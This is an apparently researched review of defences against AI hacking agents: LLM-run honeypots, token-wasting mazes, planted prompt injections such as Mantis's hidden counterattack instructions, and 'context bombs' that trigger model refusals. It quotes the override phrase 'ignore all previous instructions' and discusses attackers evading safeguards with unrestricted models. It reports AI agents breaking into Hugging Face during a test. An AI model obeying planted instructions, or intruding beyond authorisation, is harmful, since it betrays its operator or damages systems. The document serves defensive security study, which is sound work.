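Later requests are harder to handle because each reply must be consistent with all the earlier ones. If the agent opens one of the files, the model has to invent contents that fit the name, the size and everything else it has written. A file that the agent deletes must stay deleted, and a password in one file must work wherever it appears to apply.

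Small error rates therefore add up quickly. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of contradicting an earlier one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one contradiction in 78 replies is

$$1-0.99^{78} \approx 0.54$$

An agent may not notice the errors, but an attacker that checked everything would find at least one in more than half of such sessions, even if the simulator were right 99 percent of the time.

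Bridges and colleagues also explain why it has been hard to tell whether simulated honeypots work. Honeypots on the open internet mostly attract simple scripts, which don't justify the sophistication and expense of a language model. Skilled people are probably too good at spotting a simulation. They conclude that the right opponent is an AI agent, which can hold a long conversation with the honeypot and uses up resources at every step.

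### Honeyval

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, May 2026) tested that opponent by having language models imitate 16 small web applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a login service, while AI hacking agents attacked them. Each application came with a goal, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password.

Two control tasks help interpret the results. In the first, the agents attacked real versions of the applications, some vulnerable and some secure, which showed whether they could hack at all and how often they mistook a real application for a fake. In the second, the honeypots answered ordinary test requests, which showed how well they imitated the applications.

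The attackers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each run both in a simple harness and in its developer's coding tool (Claude Code or Gemini CLI). They broke into the vulnerable real applications in 59 to 99 percent of runs. Five cheap models each served as the honeypot in turn. The agents sent these honeypots an average of 78.5 requests per run, compared with 30.7 for simple honeypots with fixed rules.

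The agents had been told that they might be facing a honeypot, and they could report it and leave. On average, they identified the simulated applications as honeypots only 24 percent of the time, but they recognised the fixed-rule honeypots at a very high rate. Some of the correct identifications were little better than guesses. In one comparison, Gemini CLI labelled 33 percent of the simulated applications and 26 percent of the real applications as honeypots.

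When agents did detect a simulation, they often cited slow responses or replies that conflicted with earlier ones. One variation made the honeypot less convincing by limiting its memory. To save money, the researchers had a second model leave out the earlier conversation when a request didn't seem to need it. For DiffusionGemma, a fast model run on their own hardware, the share of ordinary tests passed fell from 89 to 28 percent, and detection by Gemini CLI rose from 50 to 82 percent. The typical delay barely changed, so slowness doesn't explain the difference.

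The agents also stayed longer with the forgetful honeypot, sending 130 requests instead of 82. Something similar happened when Vero and colleagues borrowed an idea from CHeaT and told the honeypots to convince the attacker that the application was secure. The average visit rose to 102 requests, but detection also rose, from 24 to 45 percent. A long visit helps a defender study an attacker, but it isn't good evidence that the attacker believes what it sees.

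Running costs mostly favoured the defender, with the attacker spending 3.5 times as much as the honeypot on average. A cheap attacker could reverse this. When Gemini 3 Flash, in the simple harness, attacked a honeypot run by Claude Haiku 4.5, the honeypot cost about 3.6 times as much as the attack. Speed was a bigger problem, since the five main honeypot models typically took 3 to 14 seconds to reply. DiffusionGemma cut this to 0.6 seconds.

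Honeyval doesn't show whether a simulated service protects a real one next to it, because the agent faces either a honeypot or a real application, never both.

### AgentSnare

Wang and colleagues designed AgentSnare for that situation. The real web application stays in place and works normally. Software in front of it adds hints that a maintenance login exists. The login leads to a fake computer that is mostly empty at first, and AgentSnare creates the computer's files, accounts and services as the agent looks for them.

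It keeps the fake computer consistent by dividing the work between a language model and ordinary software. The software keeps a ledger $W_t$ of every fact the agent has been shown and every change it has made. It also keeps a map of what the agent could reasonably discover next, $F_t$, so that opening a settings file may reveal a password but not an unrelated way to gain control of the machine. When the agent takes an action $a_t$ that reaches a part of the computer that doesn't exist yet, the model $M$ proposes a reply $\tilde{o}_t$ and the new facts $\Delta W_t$ needed to support it:

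$$(\tilde{o}_t, \Delta W_t) = M(h_t, a_t, W_t, F_t, q)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the agent's visit to the decoy, and $q$ describes the application the decoy protects. The software checks that the reply fits the command, agrees with the ledger and leaks no real secrets. If the reply passes, the software adds the new facts to the ledger. From then on it answers questions about them without the model, so a file has the same contents when the agent opens it again.

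The model is small enough to run on one graphics card. To train it, Wang and colleagues had a larger model play the attacker and another copy of that larger model propose three fakes at each step. They sampled four of the attacker's possible next moves for each fake and kept the fake that held the attacker in the decoy most often. This produced 24,807 training examples, none taken from CVE-Bench.

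The next experiment compared AgentSnare with two other interactive honeypots, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, on the same 15 applications and with the same four attacking models. Cowrie is a popular open-source honeypot with a prepared file system and scripted replies. HoneyLLMd writes its replies with a language model. The same hints led to all three honeypots, so the comparison shows what happened after an agent arrived.

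| Defence | Agent's actions spent on the decoy | Success reports based on the decoy | Real break-ins, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 |
| 13 static traps | – | – | 29 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 |

No agent broke into the real application, even though half of the agents' actions went somewhere other than the decoy. This may be because an agent that thinks it has found what it came for has less reason to keep testing the real application. Over 180 runs against AgentSnare, the agents reported success 724 times, and 648 of those reports rested on evidence from the fake computer.

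The result of zero break-ins is impressive but rests mainly on two attackers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of the 29 break-ins without a defence, while GPT-5.4 managed three and MiniMax M3 two. Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of the system separately, using a different MiniMax model as the attacker. It broke into six of the 15 applications when they had no defence, four when GPT-6 Luna wrote every reply without the ledger software, and one when the ledger software was added. This fits the idea that consistency matters, though a difference of three applications is weak evidence.

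Rouxii, the attack agent that recognises open-source honeypots much better when it has specific clues, was a harder test for AgentSnare. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave it signs of known honeypots and ways to sabotage them. Running on GPT-5.4, Rouxii still spent 39.6 percent of its actions on AgentSnare's decoy, slightly more than the ordinary GPT-5.4 agent (37.7 percent). It based 77.6 percent of its reports on the decoy, compared with 96.5 percent for the ordinary agent. Clues about known products may not help much against a fake computer that differs on every visit. Rouxii broke into none of the 15 applications, but it had broken into only three without a defence, so AgentSnare had few break-ins to prevent.

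AgentSnare is also fast, typically answering a command in about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers connected at once.

### The Gingerbread House

An agent facing AgentSnare can return to the real application at any time, so the defence depends on the agent choosing the decoy. Roh and colleagues report that AgentTrap, another system that puts false targets beside the real one, cut attack success only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. Their own system, from November 2026, removes that choice by moving the attacker to a copy of the application.

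Before any attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. A second agent uses the list to plan lures, such as decoy pages, hints that lead to them, and fake passwords. The system then checks the plan automatically, for example to make sure that no decoy uses a real page's address. Planning takes 7 to 16 minutes and costs a little over two dollars per application.

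During an attack, a router in front of the application monitors each visitor. It marks a visitor as a suspect after anything that looks like an attack, or after a burst of requests for missing pages. It confirms the visitor as an attacker if they touch a lure, use a fake password or attack one of the predicted weak points. From then on, the router sends all of the attacker's new requests to an isolated copy of the application with its own storage and a fake secret. The copy has the same flaws, so the attacker's exploits can still work there.

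Roh and colleagues compared this defence with no defence and with an extended version, which has stricter router rules and a language model that adds new lures to the copy during the attack. The table shows in how many tasks the attacker broke into the real application.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Planned lures and copy | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
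| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the least independent test, because the researchers developed the defence on those tasks and used the same model to plan the defence and carry out the attack. The new tasks are a better check. In the middle row, only 31 of the 40 runs with planned lures were valid, but none of the invalid runs that the researchers recorded broke into the real application either.

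With the planned lures, ARTEX broke into the *copy* on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The defence had mostly diverted ARTEX's working exploits to the copy, where they did no harm. Roh and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so they can't tell whether the defence also made exploits somewhat less likely to succeed.

The defence also works when the attacker believes nothing false, because a single touch is enough to trigger it and agents often touch things they suspect are traps. In every condition, the attackers' instructions told them to distrust convenient shortcuts. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, yet it broke into far fewer real applications. ARTEX sometimes reported planted secrets as real, but the router had usually moved ARTEX by then.

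The router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute. In 28 of the 51 valid runs with planned lures, ARTEX revealed itself by attacking a predicted weak point. A conventional security filter might have caught many of those attacks too. Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the same visitors instead of deceiving them, so it isn't clear how much of the protection comes from deception.

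The lures mattered more when the planning agent missed the real flaw, as it did in 17 of 39 plans for the CVE-Bench tasks. In one such case, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a page that didn't exist before it opened a decoy.

The extended version showed no statistically clear improvement over the planned lures. In AgentSnare, by contrast, adapting to the agent seems to be central. The difference makes sense because AgentSnare has to keep giving the agent reasons to stay, while an agent in the Gingerbread House cannot return to the real application under the same identity.

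Identifying attackers is therefore the weakest part of the design. In the experiments, each attacker had its own entrance, so the router could always match each request to its attacker. On the open internet, an attacker could switch to a new address after being moved and start again as an unknown visitor, or send many copies of an agent from different addresses.

A stricter router would make that harder but would also send more innocent users to the copy. In 117 runs, the router never moved the automated visitor that stood in for ordinary users, but this visitor only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload anything. A real customer whom the router mistook for an attacker would stay in the copy, and nobody would receive their orders.

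## Loops, mazes and overload that use up an agent's budget

A decoy can also protect a network by wasting an agent's effort, even if it doesn't deceive the agent. Every reply the agent receives uses tokens, and the harness usually keeps it in the context window, so the model processes it again at each later step. The reply may also mention another file or server that looks worth checking. The agent can use up the operator's budget of steps, money or hours before it reaches anything real.

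### Deep folders and circular trails

How much a false lead delays an agent depends on the order in which the agent follows its leads. Suppose it has ten leads, and the false one is a chain of 250 nested folders. If it takes one step along each lead in turn, it has looked at all ten after ten steps. If it follows each lead to the end before trying another, as PentestGPT did with a chain of that length, it may take 250 steps along the false one first. With a limit of 200 steps, it would then never reach the others.

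Ayzenshteyn and colleagues suspect that this habit arises partly because the model reads a long record of steps in one direction before picking the next one, and continues the pattern. Mantis includes a tarpit that exploits the same persistence in agents. The folder test favored the defender, though, because an agent with a command line can often list a whole tree of folders with one command.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe a circular trail of three files, each of which sends the agent to the next for a login, with the third pointing back to the first. Some models, including GPT-4o, recognised the loop but followed it again to "double check", reasoning that they must have missed something. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, began to invent hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight. Such inventions can waste more of the agent's budget, since it may look for the files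 and try the passwords. The reported behaviour is an observation, not a measured success rate.

The researchers also overloaded PentestGPT by luring it into listing every file it could change on a machine, more than 2,000 in all. The agent kept the list in its history, and each later step took about 60 times as long.

Newer agents lose less time to fixed traps. Wang and colleagues tested six models against six kinds of planted trap, including lures meant to waste computing time. On average, the traps influenced less than 20 percent of an agent's steps, or fewer than four out of 20.

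### How one reply raises the cost of later steps

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the cost of an agent's growing history. Suppose the agent starts with $P$ tokens of instructions, each reply adds $T$ tokens, and the run lasts $N$ steps. If the harness keeps everything, the model reads this many tokens in total:

$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples that term. A large reply of $L$ tokens at step $k$ adds another $(N-k)L$ tokens, because the model rereads it at every later step.

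For example, an agent with 5,000 tokens of instructions and ordinary replies of 500 tokens reads about 1.2 million tokens over a 60-step run. If it lists 2,000 files at step 10, at 15 tokens per file name, the list is only 30,000 tokens long, but the model reads it 50 more times. That adds 1.5 million tokens and more than doubles the total. The same list at step 50 would add only 300,000, so a defender should put bulky material where an intruder will find it early.

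If tokens cost $2 per million, the early list costs the operator $3. An operator hoping to steal a company's data will hardly notice that amount. The lost time and the crowded context window probably matter more.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on agents that were allowed to use an outside tool controlled by the attacker. For instance, a search tool might report 200 partial matches and suggest looking at the next page. In the worst of 243 runs, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens over the whole session as in its first step. This ratio overstates the effect because the opening request was only 2 to 10 tokens long. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions.

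Among the sessions with a known price, the bluntest version of the attack cost the most, at $1.43 on average. A version whose replies started small and normal-looking and grew later averaged $0.53. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, all nine runs of the blunt version ended within two turns, and the model read only about 23 times its first input on average, compared with 386 times for the version with growing replies.

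Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built a malicious tool server that leads an agent through a long chain of calls but still delivers the correct result. Because the result is correct, the victim may not notice anything wrong except the bill. The attack raised the cost of a request by a factor of up to 658.

An agent can avoid part of this cost by keeping less of the old replies it has received. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping their full text cost 21 to 36 percent more than deleting or summarising them. On tasks that depended on earlier replies, only 2 of 12 succeeded with deletion on each of two providers' models, compared with 10 and 11 with summaries. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes strict token budgets, which limit the operator's spending. A budget also helps a defender facing an intruding agent, because the agent stops when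 it reaches its limit.

### Tracebit's nine traps

The experiments on PentestGPT were small. The decoy vendor Tracebit ran a much larger study of nine traps in October 2026, with 773 simulated attacks. Each agent started with a low-privilege identity in an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and had two hours to complete any of nine objectives. Tracebit compared runs that had only ordinary canaries with runs that also had one or all of the nine traps. It excluded runs in which the model refused or its provider blocked it, so refusals did not count in the defence's favour.

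Tests like this are easy to get wrong. Tracebit's test range has around 300 cloud resources per copy. While building it, Tracebit found that agents noticed that the AWS environment was fake, discovered footholds left by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring software missed. Tracebit now starts each run in a clean copy.

One trap gives the agent real encryption to crack in stages, and another is a slow recovery service that makes it wait and retry. A third, "Grandstanding", is designed mainly to get the agent to reveal its access and intentions rather than to waste its time. In one run, GLM 5.3 identified a decoy service as effectively endless after going through 825 pages of the same six fragments.

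The staged encryption was the clearest example of delay. It raised GLM's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but GLM still reached an objective in all ten runs. A trap called HTTP parser pressure did stop some attacks. GPT-5.6 Cyber reached no objective in six of ten runs with that trap, although it had almost always succeeded without it.

Average times to reach an objective can be misleading because they exclude runs that never reached one. A trap that stops the slowest runs can lower the average even though the defence is working.

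The most effective trap was a fake security report that listed real, vulnerable targets and labelled them as canaries. With it in place, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents believed the warning and quit early. When Tracebit used all nine traps, these models reached an objective in none of 40 runs, so the fake report alone accounts for nearly all of the effect on them. They mostly failed because they believed something false, rather than because they ran out of time.

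The report's obvious weakness is that it gives the attacker a list of real targets. OpenAI's Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. Tracebit's published figures don't show why, but an agent that saw through the labels could have used the report to find those targets.

With all nine traps, the share of runs that reached any objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. For the six models with complete records, the average model bill per objective rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10. This was mostly because agents completed fewer objectives, since their total bills rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times. Astra's runs lengthened from 9 minutes to 81, and it completed 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. Some of those 81 minutes came after it had reached an objective, so not all of that time counts as delay.

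The two-hour limit also affects the results. An agent that needed two and a half hours would count as a failure in the test but might succeed in a real attack. The limit does not affect the early figures. Within five minutes, 41 of 71 baseline runs had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 runs with all nine traps.

These nine traps are harder to judge because no other group has tested them. The nearest independent evidence comes from AgentSnare, a decoy that took up half of the agents' actions in tests by Wang and colleagues. After an agent first entered the decoy, it took 57 percent of its remaining actions there. This supports the idea that a responsive decoy can keep a recent agent occupied, but AgentSnare generates new material as the agent explores, while Tracebit's traps are fixed in advance.

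### Mazes for web crawlers

Website owners use similar traps against crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, often to train language models. Nepenthes, free software released in early 2025, slowly serves an endless supply of pages that link only to more such pages. The same year, Cloudflare, a company that delivers traffic for many websites, introduced AI Labyrinth, which gives suspected crawlers links that people can't see. These links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance. The maze also helps Cloudflare identify bots, since few people would click through several pages of irrelevant text.

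A simple crawler uses very little computation on each page of a maze, because it only downloads the page and follows its links. An agent uses more, because it reads every page and may process it again at each later step, but it can also recognize that the pages are useless and leave. A maze that holds a crawler for days may therefore hold a good agent only briefly.

There is much less evidence for these mazes than for the traps in cloud accounts. In Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?*, Simon Wistow, co-founder of the web delivery company Fastly, says that some large online shops have had initial success, but he names no customers and the article gives no measurements. Wistow aims to make mass copying unprofitable for small operators that now pay almost nothing per page. A website has to recognise a crawler before it can trap it, and Frederick Jahn, co-founder of Centennal, calls the idea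 a gimmick because stealthy crawlers often never enter the maze.

Running a maze also costs its owner money. Wistow gives the example of a stupid bot that has looked at 20 million pages after five days, or about 46 pages a second. Blocking the bot would cost less. Writing each page on demand with a language model would cost even more. Against Vero and colleagues' cheapest attacker, one simulated honeypot cost more than the attack. Cloudflare avoids much of this cost by preparing its pages in advance, and Tracebit's traps use no model while they run.

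A maze can also catch visitors the owner wants. The developer of Nepenthes warned that a website using it would probably disappear from search results, because the software cannot distinguish search engine crawlers from those collecting training data. Cloudflare limits the risk by showing its links only to suspected bots and telling search engines not to index the pages. An AI agent shopping for a customer is harder to protect, because it is a bot and may behave much like an unwanted one. If the website sends it into the maze, the customer pays for the wasted tokens and the shop may lose a sale.

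### When delay helps

Delay is useful mainly when somebody uses the extra time. Suppose the first alert comes $a$ minutes into an attack and defenders need $r$ minutes to respond. Without traps, the agent would reach its target after $g$ minutes, and the traps add $d$. The delay changes the outcome only when

$$g \le a+r < g+d$$

For example, GLM's average times with and without the staged encryption give a $g$ of 4 minutes and a $d$ of about 27. If an alert comes after 2 minutes and defenders can cut off the account 20 minutes later, they stop an attack that would have succeeded without the delay. If they need 45 minutes, GLM completes the theft before they respond. If they need only one minute, they would have stopped it even without the delay. If no alert comes, the trap only postpones the theft.

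Real attacks vary widely in speed. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* cites Google's finding that one intruder took about four hours to get from a first account to deep system access, but only 15 minutes in one case. A half-hour delay might matter very little in a four-hour attack but a great deal in a 15-minute one.

An operator can avoid many delays by running several agents at once. If there are 20 false leads and one real one, and each false lead takes six minutes to rule out, a single agent working in random order tries ten false leads on average and loses an hour. Five agents that divide the leads between them lose about ten minutes, and 21 agents lose no time. The operator pays to investigate up to 20 false leads instead of an average of ten, which is cheap for the time saved.

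Parallel agents help much less if every route passes through the same slow step, such as a limit on how fast anyone can request passwords, because they all have to wait there. But defenders have few places to put such a step, because it would also slow down employees.

Separate attempts also overcome traps that stop most agents but not all. The Claude Opus model in Tracebit's study reached an objective in 3 of 10 runs against all nine traps. If runs succeed independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is

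$$1-0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they aren't really independent. Agents that share notes can also pass a false belief to each other. In November 2026, Tracebit ran six models in a version of ARTEX, an attacker whose agents work in overlapping sessions. ARTEX reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without canaries or other traps, and in 11 of 59 runs with all nine traps.

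| Model | Single agent, all nine traps | ARTEX, all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 0 | 1 of 10 |

The five models other than Astra and Opus succeeded in 11 of 49 runs as part of ARTEX and in 2 of 50 as single agents, which fits the idea that teams are harder to delay. ARTEX also tracks which assets it has tested and assigns agents to the rest, so one deep trail is less likely to use up the whole attack. But Astra did far worse in ARTEX, and the two setups differed in more than the number of agents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of working in parallel.

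A team of agents may also have weaknesses that a single agent lacks. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes ways to exhaust the language models behind automated scams. A single agent gets a task that requires it to criticise and rewrite its own answer repeatedly. A team with a supervisor gets one that triggers audit after audit, and a team of equals gets one designed to prevent agreement.

ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 runs with traps, and for five of the six models the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. In the five GLM runs that succeeded, the median time to the first objective was 48 minutes, so defenders would have about 45 minutes to respond after a typical first alert. That is enough time for a team on duty, but perhaps not for one that has to wake someone first.

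A busy attacker also creates more activity for defenders to review. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's investigators had to connect thousands of faint signals across several systems while the attack continued. According to the account that Tracebit quotes, thousands of failed attempts hid the one that worked. A maze without a clear alarm could make that problem worse by giving the agent more places to fail.

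## Planted instructions and safety triggers

Decoys and mazes leave an agent pursuing its own task, but a defender can also plant text that interrupts the task. The text may read as an instruction, which the agent carries out, or as a request for something forbidden, which makes the agent's model refuse to continue. Planted instructions worked on nearly every attack agent in a 2024 test, but some newer models recognise and reject them. Forbidden requests stopped most attacks in a 2026 test, but they depend on safeguards that an attacker may be able to avoid.

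Harmless agents face the same methods, because anyone who can write a review, an email or a calendar entry can plant text for an agent to read.

### Why a model takes data for an instruction

At each step, the harness combines the operator's task, the run's history and the newest tool output into one text for the model. It may label the parts, but as Golinelli, Drago and colleagues point out in *AgentLSD* (2026), the model still has to work out from the meaning which sentences to obey. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a sentence on a web page can look exactly like one from the operator.

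To catch a planted instruction, an agent has to ask who wrote it and whether that person has any right to direct the agent. Nothing the agent tries on the network will disprove an instruction, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Factual claims can be tested. For example, if a log lists a server as having no known flaws, the agent can try an exploit and find out. A model can be good at checking facts and bad at judging authority, or the reverse. Much planted text requires both skills because it combines a false claim with an instruction, such as a claim that an exploit has nearly worked followed by a command that supposedly completes it.

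Golinelli and colleagues tested both kinds of text on agents solving small website hacking puzzles. They added one misleading item to a page and left the real solution untouched. The two most damaging types were goal hijacks, which point the agent to a false objective such as a fake administration panel, and exploration bait, which only advertises a tempting page. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, a typical trap of either type reduced successful solutions by about half to two thirds. The bait did roughly as much damage as the hijacks even though it set no new goal, but the study had only four goal hijacks and three pieces of bait.

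Gemma-4 31B, an open model from Google, kept nearly all its solutions when traps were added. The researchers conclude that more capable models resist traps better, but their figures support this only weakly. On the five puzzles for which they report the traps' effect, DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts without traps and Gemma in 22, yet DeepSeek lost more solutions with traps. Agents that solved a puzzle despite a trap typically needed about 20 extra turns.

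### How Mantis works

Mantis, which Pasquini and colleagues built in 2024, plants instructions for attack agents. It first runs a decoy service beside the real ones. One decoy is a file server that accepts logins without a password. Another is a login page that shows a database error, a familiar sign that visitors can send their own commands to the database through the form. Both flaws are common in hacking contests, so agents tend to try them early. Mantis can also advertise the flaw in a note hidden in the decoy's greeting.

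Mantis then waits for the agent to exploit the decoy. Ordinary visitors have little reason to do this, so an exploit helps confirm that the visitor is hostile. Pasquini and colleagues also found that an agent is easier to steer once it has made some progress. On the file server, however, the "exploit" is just a login without a password. Some public file servers are set up to allow this, so it is weaker evidence of bad intent than an attack on the login page.

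Once the agent gets into the decoy, Mantis adds a message to the decoy's next reply that congratulates the agent and presents an instruction as the last step of its attack. This worked better than the well-known "ignore all previous instructions", presumably because the agent can obey without giving up its goal. Mantis picks the wording at random from a prepared set, which makes it harder to recognise. If the agent ignores the message at login, the file server can send another when the agent lists or downloads files.

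A person who visits the decoy doesn't see the instruction. Display codes make a terminal hide the text, and on a web page Mantis also puts it inside an HTML comment, which browsers don't show. The model receives the raw reply, including the hidden instruction.

The instruction has one of two purposes. The first is to stall the agent by sending it to a second file server to search the folders there for critical data. Mantis creates new folders as the agent goes deeper, gives them names that suggest backups or passwords, and repeats the instruction with every listing. The server accepts so few commands that the agent has to open the folders one at a time. No agent in the tests turned back. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at once, which raises the bill for the agent's operator.

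To counterattack, Mantis plants an instruction that leads the agent to run a command giving the defender control of the operator's machine. Models often rejected an openly malicious command, so Mantis uses one that is less obviously malicious.

### The tests on 2024 models

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three practice machines rated "very easy". This made defence harder, because agents often broke into an undefended machine within four to six rounds, leaving little time for a decoy to attract them. The attackers were AutoPenAgent, HackingBuddyGPT and an automated version of PentestGPT. All three ran on GPT-4o, and AutoPenAgent and PentestGPT also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each run had one decoy and a limit of 30 rounds, and the main experiment had 450 defended runs.

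Mantis succeeded in about 95 percent of runs, by either taking over the operator's machine or holding the agent until the limit. The agents reached their real target in less than 3 percent of runs, compared with 60 to 100 percent without a defence, depending on the agent, model and machine.

The file server decoy's counterattack worked in 148 of 150 runs, compared with about 90 percent for the login page decoy. Agents attacking the login page often made mistakes in their database commands, gave up, and attacked the real service instead. An agent that fails this way can escape the counterattack because Mantis shows its instruction only after a successful exploit.

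Every run with a decoy also had planted instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall in break-ins came from the instructions. Some agents might have wasted their rounds on the decoy even without them. The counterattacks are much clearer evidence that the instructions worked, since an agent has no reason to give up control of its operator's machine unless something in its environment leads it to.

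### Whether planted instructions still work

Pasquini and Ateniese, two of the three designers of Mantis, now prefer a different method. In *Say Shibboleth*, from November 2026, they and several new colleagues write that agents have become better at detecting and rejecting planted instructions. Their new traps make the agent reveal something about itself in order to proceed. For example, a fake service might require a written explanation before it releases a password, and the defender studies the writing to identify the model. The agent has no foreign instruction to reject, because filling in a form is a normal part of using a service.

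That paper doesn't repeat the Mantis experiment on newer models, but a related test suggests large differences between agents. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a fake service that asks the agent for a secret key from its operator's machine. The trap worked in 9 of 48 runs. All nine used DeepSeek-V4 models and occurred in two of the eight agents tested. Three agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 gave up no keys in 18 runs, and their models explicitly refused. But the Claude models were never run inside the two vulnerable agents, so the agent software may explain part of the difference.

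A fixed trap also doesn't show what a determined attacker could do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that rewrites its text after each failure. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret the testers had given them, and the first two models did so within ten rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

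That attacker could see how the model responded and keep trying. The owner of a decoy sees only the agent's next request, and may get just one or two tries before the agent leaves. But the owner can practise beforehand on the models attackers are likely to use. The success rate of over 95 percent dates from 2024, but the refusals in 2026 may partly reflect how little effort went into tailoring the traps to each model.

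### Making the model refuse

A defender can also exploit a model's own safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and some providers scan the text that reaches a model and end the session if they find forbidden material. If a defender stores such material where an intruding agent will read it, the agent may stop. This may work even on an agent that ignores planted instructions, because the agent doesn't have to believe or obey the text.

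Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports tests of this method from that summer. The company calls such a text a context bomb and notes that malware authors had already used similar text to stop AI tools from inspecting their software. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had included the method in CHeaT in 2025, though Tracebit says it knew of no earlier defensive use. Tracebit added a test of the method alone, in complete attacks by much newer models.

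Cox (2026) explains in *Context bombs* that the company wanted more than an alert because a strong agent can take over a cloud account within minutes, whereas a refusal takes effect immediately.

Tracebit needed many attempts to find text that worked. Text that made a model refuse on its own mostly failed during an attack, because by then the model had read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit first screened candidates in a small simulated cloud, where an agent came across them during routine maintenance, and kept the few that still stopped the agent. Tracebit largely avoided text about hacking, since an agent that has broken into an account has already shown that it will hack.

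The full test used the same kind of cloud account as Tracebit's October study, with ten possible attack paths. Each agent had instructions to explore fully, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and stay stealthy where possible. Half of the comparison used a clean account, and the other half added one fake secret containing a context bomb to the service that stored the account's passwords and keys. Nobody told the agents about it.

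| Model | Outcome | Clean account | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Any attack path | 91% | 15% |

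Text on sensitive biological topics stopped Claude and Gemini. Chinese text on politically sensitive subjects worked best on the other three, all Chinese models. The text often worked better when Tracebit combined it with ordinary prompt injection, such as an urgent note addressed to the AI. Refusals therefore don't fully explain the results, and a model that ignored the urgent note might be less likely to stop.

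The 152 runs work out to about 15 for each model in each condition, which is few enough for a zero to be misleading. The highest true success rate $p$ that would still produce no successes in 15 runs at least 5 percent of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.18$$

Opus might therefore still gain full access in almost one attack in five, although even that would be a huge drop from 93 percent.

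Tracebit also didn't run the test with an ordinary fake secret in place of the context bomb. The fake secret alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, since ordinary canaries stopped almost no attacks in the company's October study.

### When the text arrives too late

A context bomb does nothing until the agent reads it, and some agents completed one or two minor steps before that. Context bombs hindered serious attacks more because those attacks required more exploration.

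The number of bombs matters too. Suppose an agent wants one real secret, the defender has placed $b$ bombs beside it, and the agent reads the secrets one at a time in random order. The real secret comes before all the bombs with probability $1/(b+1)$, so the chance that the agent reads a bomb first is

$$\frac{b}{b+1}$$

One bomb gives the defender a 50 percent chance of stopping the agent in time, and four give 80 percent. Tracebit did better than 50 percent with one bomb because its attacks took many steps, and an agent that had found a useful password still had to use it.

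If the agent fetches every secret with one command, it receives the bomb and the real secret together. The model may then stop before it can use the real secret, but the harness may already have saved that secret in a log that the operator can read. The defender should therefore still replace it, and will know to do so because every agent that completed an attack path in the test also set off an alert.

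### Attackers without safeguards

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, raises the obvious objection that the method works only against agents with guardrails. He expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own computers. Anyone can download an open model, and some people remove the training that makes these models refuse.

Attackers may find it especially easy to avoid the effect Tracebit found with Chinese models. The company reached those models through Chinese providers, and in the example it shows, DeepSeek's service returned a content error that ended the run. If the provider's filter caused most of the stops, the same model on the attacker's own computer might read the text and continue. Tracebit hadn't tested modified models, so it's unclear how much of the effect would remain in them.

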